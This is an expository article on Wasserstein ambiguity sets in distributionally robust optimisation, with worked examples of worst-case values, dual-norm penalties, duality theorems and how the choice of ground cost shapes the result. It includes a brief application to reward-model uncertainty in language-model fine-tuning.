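# Wasserstein ambiguity sets for decisions under an uncertain objective

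## Choosing when the objective is only estimated

A Wasserstein ambiguity set contains all probability distributions within a chosen distance of an estimated one. The distance measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Researchers in operations research, finance and machine learning use these sets for decisions whose payoffs they know only through an estimate. They evaluate each possible decision under the distribution in the set that is worst for it, then choose the decision with the best worst-case result.

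Suppose someone must divide weight among four options with estimated values 10, 8, 5 and 1, where higher is better. If the estimates are right, the best choice is to put all the weight on the first option, which yields 10. If the first estimate is too high by 4, the same choice yields 6, and the second option would have yielded 8. The person choosing does not know beforehand which estimate is wrong, or by how much.

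The option at the top of a ranking is also the one most likely to owe its place to a lucky error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the consequence: people who take value estimates at face value and pick the highest should expect disappointment. Take three options that are all truly worth zero, and estimate each with an independent standard normal error. The highest of the three estimates averages about 0.85, while the option behind it is still worth nothing. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the effect to one inequality, which for values and unbiased estimates reads

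$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat r_i\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[\hat r_i] \;=\; \max_i r_i .$$

On the left the choice of $i$ can follow the errors, and on the right it cannot.

The curse means that the chosen option's estimated value is too high on average, but not necessarily that the choice is wrong. If all four estimates are about equally reliable, the first option may well still be the best single bet, even though it is worth less than 10 on average. Justifying spreading the weight requires a further assumption about what the decision-maker knows about the errors.

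### Objective vectors and mixtures

The list of the options' true values is the objective vector, $r = (r_1, \dots, r_n)$. It is uncertain, and its estimate is $\hat r$, here $(10, 8, 5, 1)$. A mixture $\pi$ is a list of non-negative weights on the options that sum to one. The set of all mixtures over $n$ options is the simplex:

$$\Delta_n = \Big\{\pi \in \mathbb{R}^n : \pi_i \ge 0 \text{ for all } i,\ \textstyle\sum_i \pi_i = 1\Big\}.$$

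The objective is linear when a mixture's value is the weighted average of the options' values, $\langle \pi, r\rangle = \sum_i \pi_i r_i$. Under the estimate, the mixture $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ has value $4 + 2.4 + 1 + 0.1 = 7.5$.

The same mathematics covers situations that look quite different:

- A mixture can be a lottery. The weights are probabilities, the decision-maker draws one option, and $\langle \pi, r\rangle$ is the average result over many draws. Statisticians know this as a randomised decision rule, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Statistical game* entry treats as the statistician's mixed strategy in a game against nature.
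- It can be a division of money. Pflug and Pohl (2017), in *A Review on Ambiguity in Stochastic Portfolio Optimization*, let the weights be the shares of a portfolio in each risky asset and rule out short-selling, which would make some weights negative. The weighted average is then the return the investor actually receives, with no draw involved.
- It can be a policy over answers. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fix a prompt to a language model and list every complete response it could give. The policy assigns each response a probability, and $\hat r$ holds the responses' scores under a learned proxy reward, which stands in for what people actually value. Here $n$ is finite but astronomically large.

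Suppose the decision-maker knows the probability distribution $P$ of the objective vector $r$. By linearity, the expected value of a mixture $\pi$ is $\langle \pi, \mathbb{E}_P[r]\rangle$. Wang and colleagues note that this depends on $P$ only through its mean. It is also a weighted average of the options' expected values, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and some single option is always at least as good as any mixture. A decision-maker who knows $P$ and cares only about expected value therefore has no reason to hedge.

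### Risk, ambiguity and the worst-case rule

Economists distinguish risk, where the outcome is uncertain but its probabilities are known, from ambiguity, where the probabilities are at least partly unknown. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the distinction to John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight, who both wrote about it in 1921. Daniel Ellsberg made it famous in 1961 with a thought experiment about two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, and the other holds red and blue balls in unknown proportion. Many people prefer to bet on the first, although the second may offer equal or better odds.

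An estimate such as $(10, 8, 5, 1)$ usually leaves its user facing ambiguity. It comes with no reliable account of how its errors are distributed. One response is to write down an ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$, the set of probability distributions that the decision-maker treats as possible, and to apply the worst-case rule:

$$\max_{\pi \in \Delta_n} \ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \ \mathbb{E}_P\big[\langle \pi, r\rangle\big].$$

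The value-robust choice is the mixture that solves this problem. The rule has an axiomatic defence in Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's 1989 theory of maxmin expected utility. A rival rule compares regret instead of value.

A set of two distributions is enough to show why the rule can favour a mixture. Suppose one distribution in $\mathcal{U}$ puts all its probability on the objective vector $(6, 8, 5, 1)$, in which the first estimate was 4 too high, and the other puts all its probability on $(10, 4, 5, 1)$, in which the second estimate was 4 too high. Putting all weight on the first option guarantees 6, and putting it all on the second guarantees only 4. Putting half on each gives 7 in both cases, and no other mixture guarantees as much. Mixing helps because the two errors affect different options and the decision-maker doesn't know how probable each error is. If those probabilities were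 known, a single option would again do at least as well as any mixture.

For a lottery, the figure of 7 holds only if the distribution is fixed before the draw, or at least does not respond to it. If an opponent could see the coin land and then lower the value of whichever option came up, tossing the coin would give no protection. An investor who splits money between two assets does not face this problem.

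Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and maximises the expected value under it. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and guards against every objective vector in a set, however improbable. Distributionally robust optimisation, the field that Wasserstein ambiguity sets belong to, maximises the expected value under the worst distribution in a set.

### Measuring the distance between distributions

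Transport cost determines which probability distributions belong to a Wasserstein ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate transport with two piles of sand. Each pile represents a probability distribution, and a transport plan specifies how to move sand between locations to reshape one pile into the other. In this problem, each location is a whole objective vector.

The ground cost is the price of moving one unit of probability from one objective vector to another, here usually a norm of their difference, $\|r - r'\|$. A coupling of two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution $\gamma$ of a pair $(r, r')$ in which $r$ on its own follows $P$ and $r'$ on its own follows $Q$. Couplings are the exact form of transport plans, since $\gamma$ records how much probability travels from each starting point to each destination. The Wasserstein distance of order $q \ge 1$ is the cost of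 the cheapest plan:

$$W_q(P, Q) = \Big( \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma(P,Q)} \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\|r - r'\|^q\big] \Big)^{1/q},$$

where $\Gamma(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings of $P$ and $Q$.

As an example with two-point distributions, let $P$ give probability one half each to $a = (10, 8, 5, 1)$ and $b = (8, 10, 5, 1)$, as if two equally credible assessors disagreed about which option is best. Let $Q$ give probability 0.75 to $c = (10, 7, 5, 1)$ and 0.25 to $d = (5, 10, 5, 1)$. The ground cost is the sum of absolute differences between entries, so moving from $b$ to $c$ has a cost of 5, because the first entry changes by 2 and the second by 3.

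| Move | Cost per unit | Probability moved, cheapest plan | Probability moved, dearest plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ to $c$ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| $a$ to $d$ | 7 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $b$ to $c$ | 5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $b$ to $d$ | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Average cost | | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Let $t$ be the probability moved from $a$ to $c$. Given $t$, the marginal distributions determine the other three amounts. The average distance moved is $6.5 - 8t$, and $t$ can range from 0.25 to 0.5, so the average is smallest at $t = 0.5$, when all of $a$'s probability goes to $c$. The Wasserstein distance of order 1 is therefore 2.5.

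Higher orders penalise long moves more heavily. With squared distances, the same plan still has the lowest average, $0.5 \cdot 1 + 0.25 \cdot 25 + 0.25 \cdot 9 = 9$, so the distance of order 2 is $\sqrt{9} = 3$. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) also defines a distance of order $\infty$, which uses the longest move in a plan instead of the average. That distance is 5 here, because $c$ must receive more probability than $a$ has, so some of it has to come from $b$.

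The Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ around a centre $P_0$ is the ambiguity set

$$\mathcal{U}_\delta(P_0) = \{P : W_q(P, P_0) \le \delta\}.$$

The centre of the ball is the estimated distribution, and the radius is the largest distance from it that the decision-maker considers. With radius 4 and centre $P$, the distribution $Q$ above lies inside the ball for orders 1 and 2 and outside it for order $\infty$. In general, raising the order never decreases the distance between two distributions, so it never enlarges a ball of fixed radius. At radius zero the ball contains only the centre, so the decision-maker trusts the estimate completely.

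In the running example, the centre is a point mass, a distribution that puts all its probability on $\hat r = (10, 8, 5, 1)$, and the radius is 4. Because all the probability starts at one point, there is only one transport plan to any given distribution, and the order-1 distance to $P$ is the average size of the error, $\mathbb{E}_P\|r - \hat r\|$. The distribution that is certain of $(6, 8, 5, 1)$ lies exactly on the boundary. So does the distribution that keeps $\hat r$ with probability 0.9 and lowers the first value from 10 to −30 with probability 0.1, because a tenth of 40 is also 4. The order-1 ball therefore contains rare disasters as well as moderate errors that are certain. At order 2, the rare disaster is about 12.6 from the centre, far outside the ball.

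A point-mass centre also shows why transport cost suits this problem better than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of discrepancy that compares the probabilities two distributions assign to the same outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues point out in their 2019 tutorial that a Kullback–Leibler ball contains only distributions that give no probability to outcomes that have zero probability under the centre. If the centre is a point mass, the ball contains nothing else, whatever the radius, so a decision-maker with a single estimated vector cannot use it to allow for small errors in the estimate.

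### Norms and dual norms

The ground cost needs a way to measure the size of an error vector. The usual choice is an $\ell_p$ norm, the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of the absolute entries:

$$\|x\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |x_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad \|x\|_\infty = \max_i |x_i|.$$

The $\ell_1$ norm adds the errors up, the $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the $\ell_\infty$ norm keeps only the largest error. For the mixture $\pi = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ the three norms are

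- $\|\pi\|_1 = 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1$,
- $\|\pi\|_2 = \sqrt{0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01} = \sqrt{0.30} \approx 0.548$,
- $\|\pi\|_\infty = 0.4$.

The norm $\|\pi\|_1$ is 1 for every mixture because the weights sum to one. The norms $\|\pi\|_2$ and $\|\pi\|_\infty$ depend on how concentrated the mixture is. Over four options, $\|\pi\|_2$ ranges from 0.5 for equal weights to 1 for a single option, and $\|\pi\|_\infty$ ranges from 0.25 to 1 between the same two cases.

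Every norm has a dual, which measures how far an error of size one can shift a weighted sum:

$$\|\pi\|_* = \max_{\|x\| \le 1} \langle \pi, x\rangle.$$

The dual of the $\ell_p$ norm is the $\ell_{p^*}$ norm with $1/p + 1/p^* = 1$, where $1/\infty$ counts as zero. So $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ are each other's duals, and $\ell_2$ is its own. For the same mixture:

| Norm that measures the error | Dual norm of $\pi$ | Error of size one that shifts the value most |
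|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$: 0.4 | $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ |
| $\ell_2$ | $\ell_2$: 0.548 | $(0.73, 0.55, 0.37, 0.18)$ |
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_1$: 1 | $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ |

If the total error across options is limited, as under $\ell_1$, a mixture loses the most value when all the error falls on the option with the largest weight. Under $\ell_\infty$, every option's value can be off by one at once, so the worst-case loss is 1 for any mixture. The worst-case value over a Wasserstein ball follows from the dual norm and the radius.

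### Where Wasserstein ambiguity sets come from

The transport problem is much older than its use in decision theory. Gaspard Monge posed it in 1781 as a question about moving excavated earth into embankments at the least cost. Leonid Kantorovich gave it its modern form during the Second World War, and Peyré describes this in *Numerical Optimal Transport and its Applications* as a revolution in the subject. Vershik writes in *Kantorovich Metric* that Kantorovich's 1942 note already contained the general problem, its dual and a test for whether a plan is optimal, and that Kantorovich linked it to Monge's problem only in a later note. Mathematicians then rediscovered the resulting distance so often that Vershik counts a dozen names for it. Roland Dobrushin coined "Wasserstein distance" in 1970, after finding the distance in Leonid Vaserstein's work.

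Worst-case choice originated separately in statistics, where Abraham Wald studied decisions that minimise the largest possible expected loss. In his article *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald used theorems on two-person zero-sum games to prove that such minimax solutions exist under rather weak conditions. According to a biographical account from the University of St Andrews, his 1950 book of the same title discusses this connection at length, treating statistics as a game against nature in which one side's loss is the other's gain. In 1958 Herbert Scarf applied the worst-case idea to a set of distributions, asking how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Kuhn and colleagues report that researchers in the field commonly credit him as its pioneer.

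Georg Pflug and David Wozabal brought the two lines together in *Ambiguity in portfolio selection* (2007). They drew a transport ball around the empirical distribution, which gives equal probability to each past observation of asset returns, and looked for the portfolio with the best worst case in the ball. To make the problem computable, they kept the observed returns fixed and let only their probabilities change. Their algorithm finds the best portfolio against a finite list of distributions, adds the worst distribution in the ball for that portfolio to the list, and repeats. It stops when the list no longer grows or the new distribution is no worse for the portfolio than those already listed. Finding the worst distribution is a non-convex problem, which can have local solutions that are not optimal overall, and Pflug and Pohl judge that the method needs heavy computation and a large sample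 to match later methods. Wozabal's *A Framework for Optimization under Ambiguity* (2008) replaced the infinite problem with finite ones, but those were also non-convex.

The method became practical for a wide range of problems when Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, proved that many are equivalent to finite convex programs, for which standard software finds the true optimum. Their result covers any objective value that is the smallest of finitely many convex functions of the uncertain quantities. If those functions are linear (up to a constant) and the ground cost is the $\ell_1$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, a linear program gives the worst case. Their ball contains continuous as well as discrete distributions, so probability can move to returns not yet observed. A linear objective with no limits on the possible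 values, as in the running example, is easier still, and they note that earlier work had found closed formulas for it.

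## Computing the worst case of a given choice

The worst-case value of a mixture $\pi$ over a Wasserstein ball of radius $\delta$ around a centre $P_0$ is the lowest $\mathbb{E}_P[\langle \pi, r\rangle]$ that any distribution $P$ in the ball produces. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but we don't need to search them when the objective is linear. As noted earlier, only the average objective vector matters in that case, and the set of averages available inside the ball has a simple shape.

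### From distributions to averages

Let $\hat r = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}[r']$ be the average objective vector under the centre. If the centre is a point mass, this is just the estimate. For any order $q \ge 1$ and any norm as ground cost,

$$\big\{\mathbb{E}_P[r] : W_q(P, P_0) \le \delta\big\} \;=\; \big\{s \in \mathbb{R}^n : \|s - \hat r\| \le \delta\big\}.$$

The averages of the distributions in the ball are exactly the vectors within $\delta$ of the centre's average. Wang and colleagues state this for $\ell_p$ ground costs and a point-mass centre. The argument below works for any centre with a finite $q$-th moment, which the distance requires.

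First, no distribution in the ball has an average further away than $\delta$. Take any such $P$ and let $\gamma$ be the cheapest coupling of $P$ with $P_0$. The two averages differ by the average displacement, so

$$\|\mathbb{E}_P[r] - \hat r\| = \|\mathbb{E}_\gamma[r - r']\| \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma\|r - r'\| \;\le\; \big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\|r - r'\|^q\big)^{1/q} \;\le\; \delta.$$

By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function. The first inequality applies this to the norm and the second to the $q$-th power.

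The gap can be large, since displacements in opposite directions cancel in the average but still add to the Wasserstein distance. In the earlier example with two assessors, the distributions $P$ and $Q$ have averages $(9, 9, 5, 1)$ and $(8.75, 7.75, 5, 1)$. These averages are 1.5 apart in the $\ell_1$ norm, but the order-1 distance between $P$ and $Q$ is 2.5, because some of the probability moved up by 2 in the first entry while some moved down by 3.

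Second, every vector within $\delta$ of $\hat r$ is the average of some distribution in the ball. For any $s$ with $\|s - \hat r\| \le \delta$, adding $h = s - \hat r$ to every objective vector in the centre's support gives a distribution with average $\hat r + h = s$. This shift moves every unit of probability by exactly $\|h\|$, so the new distribution is at most $\|h\| \le \delta$ from the centre for any Wasserstein order.

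The problem over distributions therefore reduces to ordinary robust optimisation, where the average objective vector can lie anywhere in a norm ball.

### The dual-norm penalty

What remains is to find the worst shift:

$$\min_{\|h\| \le \delta} \langle \pi, \hat r + h\rangle \;=\; \langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \delta \max_{\|x\| \le 1}\langle \pi, x\rangle \;=\; \langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \delta\,\|\pi\|_*.$$

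The last step is the definition of the dual norm. With an $\ell_p$ ground cost, the worst-case value is therefore

$$\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \delta\,\|\pi\|_{p^*}, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1{p^*} = 1.$$

This is the estimated value minus a penalty proportional to the radius. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) derives the same penalty for costs linear in the uncertain quantities, with a centre of $N$ equally likely observations.

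The shift that does the damage is also explicit. For $1 < p < \infty$ it lowers option $i$ by

$$-h_i = \delta\left(\frac{\pi_i}{\|\pi\|_{p^*}}\right)^{p^* - 1}.$$

In the worst case for $p = 2$, each option's average value falls in proportion to its weight. With the mixture $(0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$ and radius 4, the worst average vector is about $(7.08, 5.81, 3.54, 0.27)$, and the mixture's value drops from 7.5 to about 5.31. For $p = 1$ and $p = \infty$, the worst shifts are the worst errors of size one found earlier, multiplied by $\delta$. If several options tie for the largest weight at $p = 1$, the shortfall can be divided among them in any way.

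Now take the running example, with $\hat r = (10, 8, 5, 1)$, radius 4 and $\ell_1$ cost, so that the penalty is four times the largest weight. All the weight on the first option gives

$$10 - 4 \cdot 1 = 6,$$

and the worst average vector is $(6, 8, 5, 1)$. An even split between the first two options gives

$$9 - 4 \cdot 0.5 = 7.$$

Here $(6, 8, 5, 1)$ is again a worst case, but so are $(10, 4, 5, 1)$, $(8, 6, 5, 1)$ and every other way of dividing a shortfall of 4 between the two options.

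The same two choices guaranteed 6 and 7 earlier, when the ambiguity set contained only two distributions. The ball contains those two and infinitely many others, but none of the others makes either choice's worst case worse.

By the formula, each additional unit of radius worsens the single option's guarantee by one unit and the split's by half a unit. The two choices tie at radius 2, where both guarantee 8. At smaller radii, the single option has the better worst case.

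### Why the order and the spread drop out

The formula depends on the centre only through its average, and it does not depend on $q$. This is because the uniform shift is always a worst case, and that shift does not depend on $q$ or on the centre's other features.

The worst case is the same for every order of the Wasserstein distance. When all the probability travels the same distance, the average, root-mean-square and longest distances are equal, so raising the order never removes the shifted copy of the centre from the ball. It does remove other distributions, but none of them has a lower average than the shifted copy.

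The spread of the centre does not affect the worst-case value, because a shift moves every point equally. Suppose the two assessors' estimates form the centre, with average $(9, 9, 5, 1)$. With all the weight on the first option, the worst-case value is $9 - 4 = 5$. If the assessors disagreed far more, say with $(18, 0, 5, 1)$ against $(0, 18, 5, 1)$, the value would still be 5. A decision-maker who thinks that wide disagreement calls for more caution therefore has to use a larger radius.

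Besides linearity, the result depends on two assumptions. One is that the values are unrestricted. With all the weight on the fourth option, the formula gives $1 - 4 = -3$, which is impossible if values cannot be negative. The Jensen half of the proof still holds under such limits, so the formula remains a valid lower bound. However, the shift may leave the permitted range, and the true worst case may be milder.

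The other assumption is that the decision-maker cares only about expected value. Kuhn and colleagues show that for someone who looks at the average of the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes, the penalty on a linear objective becomes $\delta\beta^{-1/q}\|\pi\|_*$, which does depend on the order of the Wasserstein distance. The worst case then also depends on the spread of the distribution at the centre of the ambiguity set.

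### Strong duality and the price of transport

For objectives that are not linear, the average is no longer enough, and the general tool is a duality theorem. Let $f(r)$ be the value of a fixed decision when the objective vector is $r$. For $\delta > 0$,

$$\inf_{W_q(P, P_0) \le \delta} \mathbb{E}_P[f(r)] \;=\; \sup_{\lambda \ge 0}\Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\inf_{z}\big(f(z) + \lambda\|z - r'\|^q\big)\Big] - \lambda\delta^q \Big\}.$$

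Here inf and sup are the minimum and maximum, except that no point has to attain them. The theorem requires $f$ to have a finite expectation under the centre and to be lower semicontinuous, meaning that $f$ takes the lower value wherever it jumps.

The multiplier $\lambda$ penalizes transport. In the original problem, an adversary chooses the worst distribution subject to a limit of $\delta^q$ on the total transport cost. The right-hand side replaces this limit with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, offset by a fixed allowance of $\lambda\delta^q$. For each starting vector $r'$, the adversary then chooses the destination $z$ that minimizes the value plus the penalty for moving there. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, these choices can be made separately, so the search over all distributions reduces to a search over one number.

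Half of the theorem takes two lines. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give it for upper bounds on a loss; for values it runs as follows. Take any $P$ in the ball, with its cheapest coupling $\gamma$, and any price $\lambda \ge 0$. The transport cost is at most $\delta^q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f(r)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[f(r) + \lambda\|r - r'\|^q\big] - \lambda\delta^q \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\Big[\inf_z\big(f(z) + \lambda\|z - r'\|^q\big)\Big] - \lambda\delta^q.$$

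Any nonnegative dual multiplier therefore gives a valid bound on the worst case. This property, called weak duality, is useful when the best multiplier is hard to find.

By strong duality, the bound at the best dual multiplier equals the worst-case expected loss. Gao and Kleywegt prove this by constructing distributions whose expected loss comes arbitrarily close to the bound. With a multiplier slightly below the best one, the adversary's preferred plan for moving probability mass uses at least the full transport budget, and with one slightly above, it uses at most the full budget. Mixing the two plans in the right proportion uses the budget almost exactly. If the best multiplier is the smallest that keeps the bound finite, they instead mix short moves with very long ones.

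Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn first proved the theorem for order 1 and a centre made of observed data, as a step towards their convex programs. Blanchet and Murthy and, days later, Gao and Kleywegt posted extensions to arbitrary centres. Gao and Kleywegt cover every order $q \ge 1$, while Blanchet and Murthy allow transport costs that are not powers of a distance. Blanchet and Murthy also remark that Gao and Kleywegt's proof seems to assume that closed balls are compact, which fails in infinite-dimensional spaces. This does not affect a finite list of options, because the objective vectors then lie in $\mathbb{R}^n$, where closed balls are compact.

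The order matters much more for general objectives than for linear ones. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the ball has order 1. Moving probability $\delta/\rho$ a distance $\rho$ has a transport cost of $\delta$ and produces an expected loss of $\delta\rho$. Since $\rho$ can be arbitrarily large, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every positive radius. Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the order should be high enough for the transport cost to grow at least as fast as the loss. A linear objective meets this condition at order 1.

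### Recovering the formula from the price

Put $f(z) = \langle \pi, z\rangle$ into the theorem and write $x = z - r'$ for the displacement. At order 1 the adversary's problem from each starting point is

$$\langle \pi, r'\rangle + \inf_x\big(\langle \pi, x\rangle + \lambda\|x\|\big).$$

Moving a distance $t$ in the worst direction lowers the value by $\|\pi\|_* t$ but adds a penalty of $\lambda t$. If $\lambda < \|\pi\|_*$, moving farther always lowers the total, so the infimum is $-\infty$. Otherwise, no move lowers the total and the infimum is zero. The best $\lambda$ is the smallest one that avoids $-\infty$, which is $\lambda = \|\pi\|_*$, and the right-hand side becomes $\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \delta\|\pi\|_*$. Bitar (2024) uses the same step in *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization* to derive a penalty for regret.

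At higher orders the fare rises faster than the distance, so the adversary stops at a definite point. The net effect of moving a distance $t$ is $-\|\pi\|_* t + \lambda t^q$, and the price

$$\lambda = \frac{\|\pi\|_*}{q\,\delta^{q-1}}$$

makes $t = \delta$ the best stopping point. After the allowance $\lambda\delta^q$ comes off, the penalty is $\delta\|\pi\|_*$ once more. For all the weight on the first option at order 2, the price is $1/8$. The adversary moves everything by 4, which lowers the value by 4 and costs $16/8 = 2$, and the allowance is also 2. The worst-case value is 6, as before.

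### Many worst cases at order 1

At order 1 and the best price, a move in the worst direction breaks even at every distance. The adversary has no reason to prefer a short move to a long one, and so there are many worst-case distributions. In the running example with all the weight on the first option, each row of this table uses the whole radius of 4:

| Probability moved | First option's value after the move | Expected value | Order-2 distance from the centre |
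|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.1 | −30 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | −390 | 9.9 − 3.9 = 6 | 40 |

Only the first row lies in the order-2 ball of radius 4. Within that ball, the adversary can move 1% of the probability by at most 40, which lowers the expected value by just 0.4.

If the centre consists of several observations, the whole shift can also be applied to just one of them. With the two assessors above, lowering the first option by 8 in one assessor's vector and leaving the other unchanged gives the same worst-case value of 5 as lowering it by 4 in both.

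Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend using worst-case distributions for stress tests, in which an analyst checks how a candidate decision performs under the conditions most harmful to it. For a linear objective at order 1, however, many distributions attain the worst case, and a solver that returns one has picked it arbitrarily. The worst-case value is still meaningful, but the particular distribution returned with it deserves little weight.

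With other objectives, there may be no worst-case distribution. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example that amounts to an insurance policy. Suppose the estimated shortfall is zero and an insurer covers the first unit of any shortfall, so the decision-maker bears only the excess over 1. With a radius of 4, a certain shortfall of 4 costs the decision-maker 3. A shortfall of 40 with probability 0.1 costs 3.9 on average, and one of 400 with probability 0.01 costs 3.99. The average cost approaches 4, but no distribution in the ball reaches it because the insurer always pays something.

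As the disaster becomes rarer, these distributions converge to the centre of the ball, where the expected loss is zero, but their own expected losses do not converge to zero. *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls* (Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann, 2020) proves that under mild conditions a Wasserstein ball is weakly compact, which guarantees limits of this kind, and gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a worst-case distribution to exist.

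For linear objectives, the uniform shift is a worst case. More generally, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn show that a worst case exists at order 1 if the loss is concave in the uncertain quantities or if those quantities are confined to a closed and bounded set. Gao and Kleywegt show that if a worst case exists and the centre has $N$ equally likely points, then some worst case has at most $N + 1$ points. It moves all of each observation's probability to a single point, except perhaps for one observation, whose probability it splits between two points.

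## Choosing the ground cost

The worst-case value of a mixture is its estimated value minus the penalty $\delta\|\pi\|_*$, and the ground cost determines the norm in that penalty. Choosing a ground cost therefore means deciding which errors in the estimate could occur together. Let $h$ be the average objective vector minus the estimate. The adversary may pick any $h$ with $\|h\| \le \delta$. If this set contains $(-4,-4,-4,-4)$, the decision-maker thinks all four estimates could be 4 too high at once. If it contains $(-4,0,0,0)$ but not $(-4,-1,0,0)$, the decision-maker thinks that if the first estimate is 4 too high, the second can't also be 1 too high. Kuhn and colleagues note that the geometry of an ambiguity set encodes the type of estimation error and its size encodes the magnitude.

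### Total error, length and largest error

The $\ell_1$ norm limits the total error. *A framework of distributionally robust possibilistic optimization* (2022) calls this limit a continuous budget. *Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), which uses the same set in structural engineering, points out that one estimate can be off by the full $\delta$ only if all the others are exact. The penalty on a mixture is $\delta$ times its largest weight. This norm suits someone who suspects that one or two estimates are badly wrong but can't tell which.

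Wang and colleagues use $\ell_1$ in their language-model application, partly because the radius then limits the total error in the scores across all responses to a prompt. Under this cost, the worst-case error falls on a single response. They also use $\ell_1$ for a computational reason related to regret.

The $\ell_2$ norm limits the length of the error vector equally in every direction. An error of 4 in one value has the same ground cost as errors of 2 in all four values, since $\sqrt{4 \cdot 2^2} = 4$. Under $\ell_1$, the four errors of 2 would have a ground cost of 8. The penalty is $\delta\|\pi\|_2$, which depends on all the weights, not just the largest.

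Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, every value may be off by up to $\delta$ at once, so the penalty is $\delta\|\pi\|_1$. *Robust limit analysis theory* describes this box-shaped set as the most conservative of the standard ones and its solutions as over-conservative in practice.

For the running example, with radius 4, the worst-case values are:

| Mixture | Estimated value | $\ell_1$ cost | $\ell_2$ cost | $\ell_\infty$ cost |
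|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first option | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Half on each of the first two | 9 | 7 | 6.17 | 5 |
| Equal weights on all four | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The first row is the same for every norm because each allows a single value to be off by 4. The norms differ only in how much protection spreading the weight gives. Computation is seldom a reason to prefer one of them. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reports that $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ lead to linear programs and $\ell_2$ to a second-order cone program, and standard software solves both.

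### Why the ℓ∞ cost never changes the choice

Since $\|\pi\|_1 = 1$ for every mixture, the worst-case value under the $\ell_\infty$ cost is $\langle \pi, \hat r\rangle - \delta$. Every mixture loses the same amount, so the one with the highest estimated value also has the best worst case. In the example, the adversary lowers every value by 4, to $(6, 4, 1, -3)$, and the first option still has the highest value.

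A decision-maker who picks $\ell_\infty$ out of caution gets the lowest guarantees in the table at a given radius, but makes the same choice as one who trusts the estimate completely.

*Dual Representation of Robust Risk Measures and Uncertainty Sets* (2026) contains a close parallel. A risk measure assigns a number to an uncertain payoff, such as the capital a bank should hold against it. If the payoff may be off by up to $\epsilon$ in every state of the world, the robust risk measure equals the original plus $\epsilon$ for every payoff. If the limit is instead on the error's $L^p$ norm, with finite $p$, the adjustment depends on how unevenly the measure weights the states.

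The penalty is constant because the weights are non-negative and sum to one. If an investor sells short and holds weights of 1.5 in the first asset and −0.5 in the second, the absolute weights sum to 2 and the penalty doubles. If an investor keeps some money in cash, the penalty applies only to the part at risk.

Beliefs about the errors can also fall between $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$. *Robust limit analysis theory* lists a budget set that limits both the largest error and the total. Suppose no average value can be off by more than $b$, and the total error is at most $\Gamma b$ for a whole number $\Gamma$. The adversary takes $b$ off each of the $\Gamma$ options with the largest weights, so the penalty is $b$ times the sum of those weights. With $b = 2$ and a total of 4, putting all the weight on the first option guarantees 8, and splitting it evenly between the first two guarantees 7. The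 $\ell_1$ cost with the same total gave 6 and 7, so adding the cap on individual errors changes which choice has the higher guarantee.

### Equal radii do not mean equal ambiguity

At the same $\delta$, the $\ell_1$ ball lies inside the $\ell_2$ ball, which lies inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball. With four options, the $\ell_1$ ball has 1/24 of the volume of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and the $\ell_2$ ball has about 31%. So the table above compares different amounts of ambiguity as well as different shapes.

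One way to put the norms on a more equal footing is to start from a single belief about the errors. Suppose the four errors are independent and normal with standard deviation 2, and choose each radius so that the ball contains the error vector with probability 90%. The resulting figures, calculated for this example and not taken from a source, are:

| | $\ell_1$ cost | $\ell_2$ cost | $\ell_\infty$ cost |
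|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | 9.6 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Worst case, all on the first option | 0.4 | 4.4 | 5.5 |
| Worst case, half on each of the first two | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Worst case, equal weights on all four | 3.6 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

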